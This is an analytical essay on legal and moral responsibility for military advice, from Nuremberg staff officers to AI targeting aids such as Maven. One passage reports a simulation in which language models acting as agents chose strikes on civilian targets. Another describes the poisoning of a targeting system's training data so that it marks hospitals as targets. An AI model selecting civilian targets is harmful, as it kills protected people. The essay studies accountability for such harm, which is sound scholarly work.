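In the *High Command Trial* (1948), the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg considered the acts of Otto Woehler, chief of staff of the German 11th Army in 1941. He knew that the army had received the Commissar Order, which required troops to kill captured Soviet political officers, and that units were carrying it out. The prosecution did not prove that he had passed the order on, so the judges left responsibility for it with the army's commander.

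On 5 September 1941, however, Woehler signed an order for army headquarters under which military police were to interrogate and shoot civilians who were "sufficiently suspected" of spying, sabotage or partisan activity. The order explicitly included boys and girls. The judges thought it was the kind of order a chief of staff would issue without asking the commander. They held Woehler responsible, adding that if the wording was a mistake, it was his job to correct it.

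The judges applied the same distinction to the mobile killing squads that murdered about 90,000 people, mostly Jews, in the army's area. The squads took their instructions from the security police, not from Woehler, and his knowledge of the murders was not enough to convict him. But he had signed orders assigning squads to particular places, which the judges considered within a chief of staff's own sphere. When he learned that 97 Jews had been shot at Kodyma, he testified, he told his commander. The judges wrote that if he did, nobody could have expected more of him.

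Woehler received an eight-year prison sentence. Some of the findings against him concerned his later service as a commander, so the sentence does not show how severely the judges would have punished his staff work alone.

#### Accomplices and principals today

Under the *Rome Statute*, an adviser's liability depends on how the adviser took part and what the adviser intended or knew. Article 25 covers people who solicit or induce a crime, so a staff officer who urges a commander to shell families can be liable without drafting or signing anything. It also covers people who aid a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, either to further the group's criminal activity or knowing that the group intends the crime. The ICTY required a less demanding mental state for aiding and abetting. The helper had to know that the assistance would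 help to commit the crime, but did not have to want the crime to happen.

An adviser can even be the principal perpetrator. If the intelligence officer knows that the warehouse is full of families and, to have them killed, tells the commander that it is full of shells, the officer commits the crime through the commander and cannot use the commander's innocence as a defence.

None of these rules makes an adviser liable for mere carelessness. An intelligence officer who mixed up two warehouses on the map has contributed as much to the deaths as one who lied, but lacks the state of mind that each form of liability requires.

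### Radivoje Miletić

The ICTY convicted Radivoje Miletić, a staff officer who acted mainly by writing drafts and reports. In 1995 he was chief of operations and training in the Main Staff of the Bosnian Serb army. That March the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, issued Directive 7, which contained a plan to force the Muslim population out of Srebrenica and Žepa, two enclaves that the United Nations had declared safe areas. The army was to create "an unbearable situation of total insecurity" there and to cut supplies without attracting attention.

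Miletić, whose superior called him "the soul of the Main Staff", drafted the directive. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2010), the trial judges did not settle how much of its content was his, but found that he knew the final text well, including the incriminating parts. He also had a role in restricting supply convoys. During the attacks in July, he collected reports from the units, passed what he learned to Karadžić and the army's commander, Ratko Mladić, and sent information back to the field.

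The prosecution and defence spent much of the trial on his exact powers. The judges found that he had taken over some of the chief of staff's duties but had not officially stood in for him. They judged him by his acts, not his title. By using his position "to inform and advise", he had enabled the decisions that carried out the plan.

The judges convicted Miletić under joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which members of a group with a common criminal plan are liable for committing its crimes. Each member must contribute significantly to the plan and share its intent, and the judges found that Miletić did both. By a majority, they also convicted him of murder, because killings at Potočari, where the people of Srebrenica had fled, were a foreseeable result of the plan. They sentenced him to nineteen years in prison.

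On appeal, Miletić argued that the trial judges had ignored evidence that his acts were part of his normal and legitimate duties. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2015) records that the appeal judges dismissed this argument. They reversed his convictions only in relation to men who had fled from Žepa across the Drina to Serbia, because the trial judges had not found that any of them were civilians. They reduced his sentence to eighteen years, according to the press release *Appeals Chamber upholds convictions of five senior Bosnian Serb officials for Srebrenica* (ICTY).

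Foertsch and Miletić both knew of crimes and had no command of their own. Foertsch had tried to get unlawful orders withdrawn, while Miletić drafted the plan, helped to carry it out and shared its aim. On this reasoning, an officer who compiled the same reports as Miletić in July 1995 without knowing of the plan would not have been guilty. The Rome Statute does not use the term "joint criminal enterprise", so ICC prosecutors would have to charge an officer like Miletić as a joint perpetrator or as a contributor to a group's crime.

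### The legal adviser

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders at the appropriate level on the Geneva Conventions and the protocol, and on how to teach these rules to the troops. It does not require a lawyer in every battalion or a consultation before every attack.

A legal opinion is a recommendation, and the lawyer has no veto unless national rules provide one. The opinion can still affect a later trial, since a commander who shelled a warehouse after a lawyer had warned that it was full of civilians could hardly claim not to have known. Following bad legal advice gives a commander limited protection. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is generally no defence, unless it means the commander lacked the required state of mind or the narrow rule on superior orders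 applies.

Lawyers also depend on facts supplied by other people. An adviser who is told that a warehouse is an ammunition store will probably answer that the brigade may attack it. That answer is correct if the report is true, but it is not further evidence for the report. To test the report, the lawyer would have to ask who identified the building, when, and from what evidence.

Legal advisers can also be criminals. Rudolf Lehmann headed the legal department of the German armed forces' supreme command and helped write the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order. One general wanted the military courts to keep jurisdiction over doubtful cases. Lehmann objected that the troops would then hand over exactly those cases, and the final order gave the courts no jurisdiction. The judges concluded from his testimony and the documents that he had feared the courts would acquit defendants and Hitler would then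 criticize the courts. They wrote that he was ready to sacrifice innocent lives to avoid that criticism.

The US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found that he had made only an immaterial change to the wording of the Commissar Order and had no criminal connection with it. The judges also could not trace to him any of the vicious provisions of the Commando Order, which concerned the killing of captured enemy raiders. They still held him responsible for that order because he knew it was criminal and helped produce its final form. He was sentenced to seven years in prison.

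### Checking a target before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the main duties of care in an attack. It begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. It then places more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not forbid attacking it;
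- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack if they can expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians.

An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The people carrying out the attack are often the first to see this. If circumstances permit, the attacker must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to put civilians in the least danger.

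The words "plan or decide" extend these duties beyond the commander. During the negotiations, some governments worried about burdening junior officers. Switzerland accepted the specific duties only for commanders of battalions and higher units, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. On the ordinary meaning of "plan or decide", both the artillery officer who planned the attack on the warehouse and the commander who decided on it had a duty to verify the target. It is less clear whether the intelligence officer did, because marking a building on a map is not obviously planning an attack, although the mark may have been the only reason for the attack.

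Neither those who order an attack nor those who advise on it can meet the duty just by pointing to the other. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol accepts that people who plan long-range attacks must rely on information from others, but it adds that if they have even slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

The United Kingdom's 1998 statement defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A brigade under fire, with twenty minutes to decide and no drone, can do less than an air force headquarters that has had a target on its list for a month. Equipment can also raise the standard. If the brigade has software that reliably recognises people in drone video, running it on the footage of the warehouse may be a feasible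 precaution. If the software found no one, the brigade would still have to consider whether the building was empty, because ordinary video does not show people under a roof.

A breach of Article 57 is not in itself a war crime. *Duty of commanders*, an entry in a guide to humanitarian law, explains that a commander may violate that law through conduct that does not meet the ICC's definition of a war crime. The state may be responsible for the breach and may owe compensation. The planner who failed to check the warehouse faces an international court only if he or she had the state of mind that a particular crime requires.

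### Dereliction of duty

Military codes can punish the carelessness that war crimes law leaves out. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial may convict a service member who is "derelict in the performance of his duties". The prosecution must prove that the accused had a certain duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

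Neglect is failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same situation. Culpable inefficiency is inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. Someone who tried hard but lacked the ability is not derelict, so an army cannot use the article to punish an untrained analyst for misreading a new program's output, and would do better to find out who assigned the analyst to that work.

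The duty in a dereliction charge can come from a treaty, a statute, a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedures or the custom of the service. Suppose a brigade's procedures require a second source for every target, and an intelligence officer copies a warehouse from a program's list without looking for one. The officer may be guilty of dereliction even though nobody intended to harm a civilian. A commander who knew the section had stopped checking and let it continue may also be guilty. Without a written procedure, the prosecution would have to find the duty elsewhere, and the defence could argue that everyone in the brigade trusted the list.

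An army can make the case easier to prove by requiring the check in a general regulation. Article 92 also punishes violations of lawful general orders and regulations, and in those cases the prosecution does not have to show that the accused knew of the rule.

The penalties are light compared with those for war crimes. Dereliction through neglect carries a maximum of three months' confinement, or eighteen months if it results in death or grievous bodily harm. Wilful dereliction carries a maximum of six months, or two years if it has either result. Commanders and military prosecutors can also decline to bring a case, and may prefer a reprimand. The code will not normally apply to an engineer at the company that wrote the software.

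### Four roles and four grounds

One person may hold several of these roles at once. The table assumes that the attack hit civilians and that the US code applies to everyone in the headquarters.

| Role | Own order | Command responsibility | Taking part in a crime | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | No | Only for crimes by people under the officer's own effective control | Yes, if the officer knowingly supports a crime, for example by lying about a target | Yes, for neglecting a duty to check or report |
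| Recommends | No, unless the "recommendation" comes from someone with authority and is really an order | Only for crimes by people under the officer's own effective control | Yes, if the officer urges a crime or knowingly advances a criminal plan, as Miletić did | Yes, for neglecting a duty to check before recommending |
| Drafts | No, if the commander decides; yes, if the officer issues a criminal order in the commander's name | Only for crimes by people under the officer's own effective control | Yes, if the officer knowingly puts a criminal plan into the form of an order, as Lehmann did | Yes, for neglecting a duty in preparing the order |
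| Orders | Yes, with the intent or knowledge that the crime requires | Yes, for crimes by forces under effective control that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, repress or refer | Yes, if the commander also plans or assists the crime | Yes, for neglecting a duty to verify or supervise |

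## Whether responsibility disappears when software advises

Suppose a program, instead of the intelligence officer, had marked the grain warehouse as an ammunition store. The intelligence officer passed the mark on, the artillery officer planned the fire, and the commander signed the order after every check the brigade's procedures required. The strike killed thirty people. If the intelligence officer had made the mistake alone, the army could have asked how it happened and disciplined the officer for any neglect, but it cannot discipline a program.

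Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for deaths like these. Adapted to a headquarters, their argument runs as follows:

1. When a commander acts on bad advice, an adviser with duties normally answers for the quality of that advice.
2. Software has no duties and cannot answer for anything.
3. A commander who reasonably relied on the software is not at fault.
4. The developers neither foresaw nor controlled this particular use of it.
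5. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Philosophers call this result a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Matthias argued that because makers and operators can no longer predict what such machines will do, nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. Society must either give up the machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

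Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war by asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime. Sparrow considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejected all three. Sparrow argued that an army that insisted on blaming the officer would sometimes hold officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

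"Nobody is responsible" can mean that nobody deserves moral blame, that a court has nobody to convict, or that nobody with authority makes anyone explain what happened. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Premises 1 to 4 mostly concern moral blame.

### From machines that act to machines that advise

Matthias and Sparrow had in mind machines that act without waiting for a person. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example of what changes when a machine only advises. A security service uses a program to flag threats in video, and the program flags an unarmed man for reasons no user could have predicted. Someone looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and dismisses the flag. If the same program steered an autonomous weapon, the man might be dead before anyone looked.

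With a decision aid, a person must act on the software's error before it causes harm, so Sparrow's complaint about lack of control is much weaker. The brigade commander, for example, controlled whether the guns fired.

But that person is a safeguard only if they can catch the error. The man in the video was visibly unarmed, but nobody could see families under a warehouse roof. Wood and Rebera themselves warn that people who supervise a system may understand it poorly, be unable to follow every step, or trust it too readily. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the common assumption that decision aids are benign because they merely assist people. The argument therefore still applies, but only where a commander controls the attack and has no practical way to tell good advice from bad.

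Advisory software also gives commanders and developers new excuses. The commander can say that the program identified the target, and the developer can say that a human made the decision. The judges in the High Command case heard similar excuses from generals and their staff officers, and rejected both.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 overstates what happens with human advisers. An intelligence officer can check two sources and still be fooled by a good decoy, and the commander then shells the wrong building even though nobody was careless. Armies have always had such cases. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, similarly argues that accountability gaps for autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, concedes that a gap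 already exists but does not accept it as inevitable. It also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine warfare, partly because armies increasingly use decision aids that mix the two.

Heller's comparison is the right one to make, but it omits an adviser's motive to be careful. Human advisers may take more care because they might have to explain their mistakes. That prospect has no effect on a program, so an army that replaces an adviser with software has to give somebody else that reason to take care.

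Few people dispute premise 2. The US Defense Department's law of war manual states that its rules bind persons and that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, adds that a machine cannot feel guilt or suffer from punishment. One could object that corporations have no feelings either, yet American courts convict them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the claim that nobody could fittingly be punished when a robot does harm.

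Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that suspending a company's licence also affects its managers and owners, but argues that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the usual aims of punishment. That goes a little too far, because switching off a program does prevent it from doing more harm. But an army can withdraw a faulty program for the same reason it scraps a faulty gun, without calling it punishment.

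#### Reasonable reliance

Premise 3 is true of some commanders but not others. A commander who relies on an engineer's advice about a bridge can ask when the engineer measured the current. With many AI programs, the user cannot tell why the program marked one warehouse and not the one beside it. Sometimes an expert could work it out, but sometimes even the developers cannot. The commander then needs another reason to rely on the mark, such as a record of how often earlier marks in similar terrain proved right, or confirmation from a second source.

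Writers disagree about how much a commander has to know about the program itself. Coco describes one position that users should have an advanced understanding of how a system works, and another that this would burden them unreasonably and they need only know what effects to expect in the setting where they use it. Spadaro wants commanders to understand a weapon well enough to judge whether their troops can use it lawfully in the circumstances, and regards this as implicit in the duty of constant care. For decision aids, requiring users to know only the expected effects seems more workable. A brigade commander needs to know if the program performs badly on buildings with metal roofs, but doesn't need to know how its inner layers work.

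The commander may also have done something wrong by choosing to rely on the program, before it marked the warehouse. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. It reports 90 simulated crises in which language models chose actions for the warring states. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. These models are old, and they acted as agents rather than advisers, so the figures don't show what would happen in a headquarters today. But anyone choosing between the two could have learned in advance which was more likely to pick civilian targets. Drinkall concludes that selecting a model is a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk.

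If the brigade commander chose the program, the commander can deserve blame for that choice even if the order to fire was reasonable when it was given. If a higher headquarters imposed the program, that headquarters is to blame for the choice.

#### What developers can foresee

Premise 4 confuses foreseeing a particular mistake with foreseeing a rate of mistakes. The developers could not have known that their program would mark this warehouse on this afternoon, but they could have known that it marks some warehouses wrongly. Suppose that one mark in twenty is wrong and that errors are independent. A brigade that shells 100 marked buildings without further checks should expect to hit five wrong ones, and its chance of hitting no wrong ones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A developer who knew the error rate and withheld it could hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable.

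Developers also have less control than this may suggest. If they tested the program on desert footage and told the army so, and a headquarters then used it on snow-covered farms, the headquarters is the more obvious one to blame. The law protects developers further. According to Coco, the makers of autonomous weapons typically owe no duty of care to the forces that use them or to the people the weapons may hit. A developer can therefore deserve moral blame without having broken any legal duty.

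#### The missing candidates

Even if premises 2 to 4 were true, the conclusion would follow only if no one but the commander and the developers could be responsible. A headquarters that replaces part of its staff with software still has people who tested the program, set the score at which a building appears on the list, trained the analysts, and decided whether a mark needs a second source. These people now have much of the influence the intelligence officer had over the advice, and an army can give them the officer's duties too.

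In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command offers a way to settle who is responsible for what autonomous robots do. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman thinks that people's existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine the blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Both were writing about machines that act. Their case is easier to make for decision aids, because a human also approves every attack.

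Redistributing responsibility has a weakness that lawyers and philosophers call the problem of many hands. When twenty people each contribute a little to an error, an investigator may find that each fell only slightly short of what was required. The tester tried the program on too few warehouses, the trainer skipped a slide about metal roofs, and the analyst was tired. Together, such small faults can cause thirty deaths even though no one did anything terrible. This finding differs from premise 5 because responsibility is spread thinly among people whom an inquiry can name.

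### Answering without being at fault

Command accountability does not depend on premise 3, because it never required fault. Commanders answer for their unit's conduct, including its use of software. Champagne and Tonkens propose something close to this for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. An officer who takes command of a brigade has already accepted responsibility of that kind.

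The rule ensures that someone has to answer, but it cannot make a careful commander blameworthy. Sparrow's fairness objection therefore still applies to any army that goes beyond asking for an explanation and ruins a commander's career over an error the commander could not have caught.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the institution behind it.

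One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They made mistakes, but the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on to them. An inquiry that blamed only the operators would have left the misleading light in other control rooms.

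Similarly, an army that dismisses the brigade commander but keeps the program unchanged will still have the same fault in its other brigades. However, Elish's idea does not excuse a commander who chose the program, ignored a warning about metal roofs and had an hour to send up a drone, because that blame is the commander's own.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the machine too readily. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. Colleagues who see a weapon this way may be too forgiving of the person who used it.

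Armies can meet much of Elish's objection by applying command accountability at every level. A general who orders all brigades to use the program also answers for those brigades. If investigators examine only the officer who signed last, they apply the rule to just one of the officers it covers.

### Can software be a subordinate?

Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* covers crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's effective control. If a program could count as part of those forces, the commander might be liable for failing to control it.

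Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that autonomous software can fill the role of a subordinate. According to Spadaro, they reason that commanders can withdraw or replace such a system and limit it to an area, a target or a period, much as they direct soldiers. Some lawyers hold that a commander can be liable for the crime of a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a commander can also be liable when a machine without intentions carries out the physical part of a crime.

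Spadaro rejects both steps. Being able to withdraw and replace something does not make it a subordinate, since commanders do the same with artillery pieces. Effective control would also require the ability to punish a program or refer it to a prosecutor, which a commander cannot do. Excuses cover exceptional cases among people, who can normally form an intention, whereas no machine can. Coco also regards AI systems as tools, which makes it problematic to class them as subordinates.

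Spadaro's argument is more convincing, and the case for treating software as a subordinate is even weaker when the software only advises. When a program marks a warehouse, the gun crew performs the physical part of the crime, which an autonomous weapon would carry out itself. Even Scharf and Bazzy, who want courts to recognise "digital subordinates", accept that decision aids are not sentient and that prosecutors must find a blameworthy human.

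Command responsibility still applies when a subordinate uses software. If an analyst knowingly uses the program's list as cover for shelling families, and the commander should have known and did nothing, the commander is responsible for that failure because the analyst is a subordinate who used the program to commit a crime.

### Is there a crime if nobody intended one?

At the ICC, an honest mistake about a target, such as a warehouse, does not amount to the crime of attacking civilians, whether the mistake starts with a program or an officer.

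The legal analysis changes when somebody tampers with the program. Coco imagines a specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals and shelters as military targets. If the system carries out the attack, Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, because the machine is only an instrument. With a decision aid, a deceived commander decides whether to attack, so the rule on committing a crime through another person also fits. The specialist is in the same legal position as the intelligence officer who lied about the warehouse.

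Spadaro argues that the first malfunction of an autonomous weapon may be nobody's crime, but it puts the operator and the operator's superior on notice. From then on, the superior may have to suspend the system until it is fixed. By the same reasoning, if a program has already mistaken a grain store for an ammunition store, an analyst who keeps passing the targets it marks to the guns unchecked can no longer claim to have had no warning.

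A warning alone may not be enough for a conviction at the ICC, whose appeal judges have required virtual certainty that the result will follow. A commander who knows that one mark in twenty is wrong is almost certain to hit some wrong buildings in 100 attacks, but expects each attack to hit a military target. A prosecutor could rely on the near certainty of errors across the whole series. The defence would answer that the crime is intentionally directing a particular attack at civilians. The defence has the stronger position on the wording of the crime.

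#### Cho's presumption of recklessness

*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026), published in the UC Law SF International Law Review, examines this problem under the Rome Statute, using targeting systems that Israel deployed in Gaza as its case study. Decision aids keep a human in charge, but their opacity and bias make it harder to establish who committed the criminal act and with what state of mind. Cho sees this as a potential responsibility gap that may let commanders escape liability for war crimes.

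Cho proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorise the use of high-risk decision aids or fail to prevent it. They would be liable unless they could show due diligence in deploying a system that they could expect to create significant risks of unlawful harm. The burden of producing evidence would fall on the commanders, who are better placed than the prosecutor to explain why they trusted the program. A commander could present the test results, the training records and the rule on second sources, and would struggle to rebut the presumption without any of these.

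The presumption addresses a difficulty for prosecutors, who may never find out what a commander thought about a score on a screen. It also keeps some link to fault, because a careful commander could rebut it. But the ICC could hardly adopt it under the present treaty. Most crimes require intent under Article 30, so a presumption of recklessness would not be enough to convict. Article 67 also gives every accused person the right not to bear a reversed burden of proof or "any onus of rebuttal". States would probably have to amend both articles, or adopt the presumption in national law where their constitutions allow it.

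### Blame, conviction and being called to account

Small changes to the warehouse case can alter one kind of responsibility and leave the others as they were.

| What happened | Who deserves moral blame | Who is criminally liable for a war crime | Who is called to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested and checked with care, and the program failed in a way nobody could have expected | Probably nobody | Nobody | The commander, under command accountability |
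| A testing office knew that the program confused grain stores with ammunition stores and told no one | The people in the office who knew | Probably nobody at the ICC, unless they meant civilians to die or knew that they would | The testers, but only if the inquiry looks beyond the brigade |
| The commander knew about the families and used the program's mark as a pretext | The commander | The commander | The commander, if anyone investigates |
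| An enemy specialist corrupted the program | The specialist | The specialist | Perhaps nobody, if investigators cannot identify or reach the specialist |

Only the first row describes a true responsibility gap in the moral sense, and human staffs produce such cases too. The second row is more troubling because people deserve blame, but international criminal law largely doesn't cover them and a brigade-level inquiry may never identify them. Testers in uniform could still be charged with dereliction.

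Better records would help an inquiry find the people responsible. A log could show when the program marked the warehouse, what score it gave, and how long the officer looked at the mark before passing it on. Nobody recorded that much about Moltke's last talk with Hentsch. But *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on command judgement, warns that "Traceability is not Accountability". Somebody with authority still has to open the log, question the officer and the program's suppliers, and be able to impose consequences on them.

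## Recommendations in targeting

The brigade's attack on the warehouse went wrong because of one mark on a map. A headquarters running an air campaign has to sort thousands of such marks. It does this through the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's objectives through target selection and approval to attack and assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase version for US joint forces, which combine units from several services. Some of the phases can run at the same time.

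In the table below, a component is one part of a joint force, such as its air or land forces. The last column draws mainly on two accounts of the US military's Maven Smart System: Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

| Phase | Who traditionally advises | Who decides | What an AI decision aid can now do |
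|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts | The joint force commander | Help interpret the enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts, intelligence agencies and the components | The commander, or a board acting for the commander, validates targets | Spot objects in images, combine sources, propose targets and rank them |
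| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists, and staff certified to estimate civilian harm | Component commanders choose the means of attack | Match munitions to targets and help estimate the damage |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Component planners and the operations and intelligence staffs | The joint force commander approves the target list, and the components issue orders | Propose and rank the units that could carry out a strike |
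| 5. Mission planning and execution | Unit planners, analysts and sensor operators | Commanders with authority over the attack | Follow the target on live video and pass on the order to strike |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts, who may recommend another attack | The commander | Estimate the damage from new images |

The first row is the least certain. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found few details about how AI is used at the strategic level. Most of their examples came from planning and conducting particular operations.

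The division of work between people and AI may also be changing. The US Defense Department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report on internal documents, relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator starts each action under the existing procedure, while the new version envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

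### Six acts behind "picking targets"

News reports often say that software picks targets, which could mean any of six acts. Suppose an air headquarters notices the grain warehouse in satellite images weeks before any attack and suspects that it holds ammunition.

An analyst nominates the warehouse for further work, which is only a recommendation, and opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal notes.

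US intelligence agencies may then vet the target, checking that the building is what the analyst thinks it is. Vetting every target would overload the agencies, so the commander asks for it only where the risk of a mistake is high or the building may also have a civilian use. The agencies' answers are advice and do not limit the commander's authority to decide. They are meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

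Validation is a decision by a board or similar body on whether an attack would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions attached. Schools, hospitals and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

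The components next nominate validated targets for attack in a particular period, and the staff merges them into one ranked draft list. A cut line marks roughly where the aircraft and weapons will run out. A warehouse just below the line will probably not be attacked in that period, although nobody has decided to spare it.

Certified staff also estimate the civilian harm that each suitable weapon would cause. Under the 2018 doctrine, the decision to strike must not rest on numbers alone, and cases in which the likely harm exceeds a set limit go to the defense secretary or the president. Finally, the joint force commander or a delegate approves, rejects or changes the ranked list.

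An AI decision aid can nominate and rank targets, make estimates, and help with vetting. Under the doctrine, people still validate and approve targets. But a board member who validates a target because a program found no conflict with the no-strike list has relied on the program for much of the validation.

The acts are easiest to tell apart in deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that the staff knows about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the next 24 hours. The same standards apply, but the staff may know less about the target before the attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find, identify and attack a target with a much shorter approval process. The brigade at the river found its warehouse that afternoon, so the warehouse had no target folder and had not been vetted or reviewed by a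 board.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that operators experimented with the video tool and turned it into a targeting tool. A legal review that approved the first use would not necessarily cover the second.

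The present system puts drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and other information on one map. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Image-recognition programs draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can select the box, compare the units able to attack the target by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same program.

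Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to another. By September the count was "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Moving detections by hand was slow and probably introduced errors, but at each transfer somebody handled the target and had a chance to ask what it was. A headquarters that removes those transfers may need to deliberately add some of those questions back.

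Palantir has also added large language models. Users can ask them questions in ordinary language, have them analyse uploaded documents, and build assistants for particular tasks. A former technology chief of the programme said the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the classified networks where Maven runs.

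Published accounts disagree about what Claude did in the war with Iran. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) likewise states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Defense One, citing the journalist Shashank Joshi, reported that Claude does not recommend targets but helps to coordinate Maven's other programs. Both descriptions could be accurate if other parts of Maven produced the suggestions and Claude helped users to retrieve them.

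In March 2026 a defence official described a more direct role for AI, in which people give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it which to strike first. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reports that the official described this as something the military might do and did not confirm that it was doing so.

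For a commander, it matters which program did the ranking, because an image-recognition program and a language model fail in different ways. The model can also change. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Even if the screen looked the same, a commander who had spent a year learning when to distrust one model's advice would have to learn this again for the next model.

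### The figures from Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Two figures recur in discussions of AI in that war: about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

The first figure is well supported as a count of targets hit. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) gives the same number but takes it from the Washington Post report that Hvylya also used. Kane and Chaudhry's statement that the military generated roughly 1,000 targets with Claude is a different claim, because targets hit in one day may all have been found earlier.

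The second figure is better read as a count of targets than of strikes. DefenseScoop quoted Stanley as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also counts targets, including more than 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* instead reported 13,000 airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry repeated the number as total strikes. The two counts may differ because one target can need several strikes.

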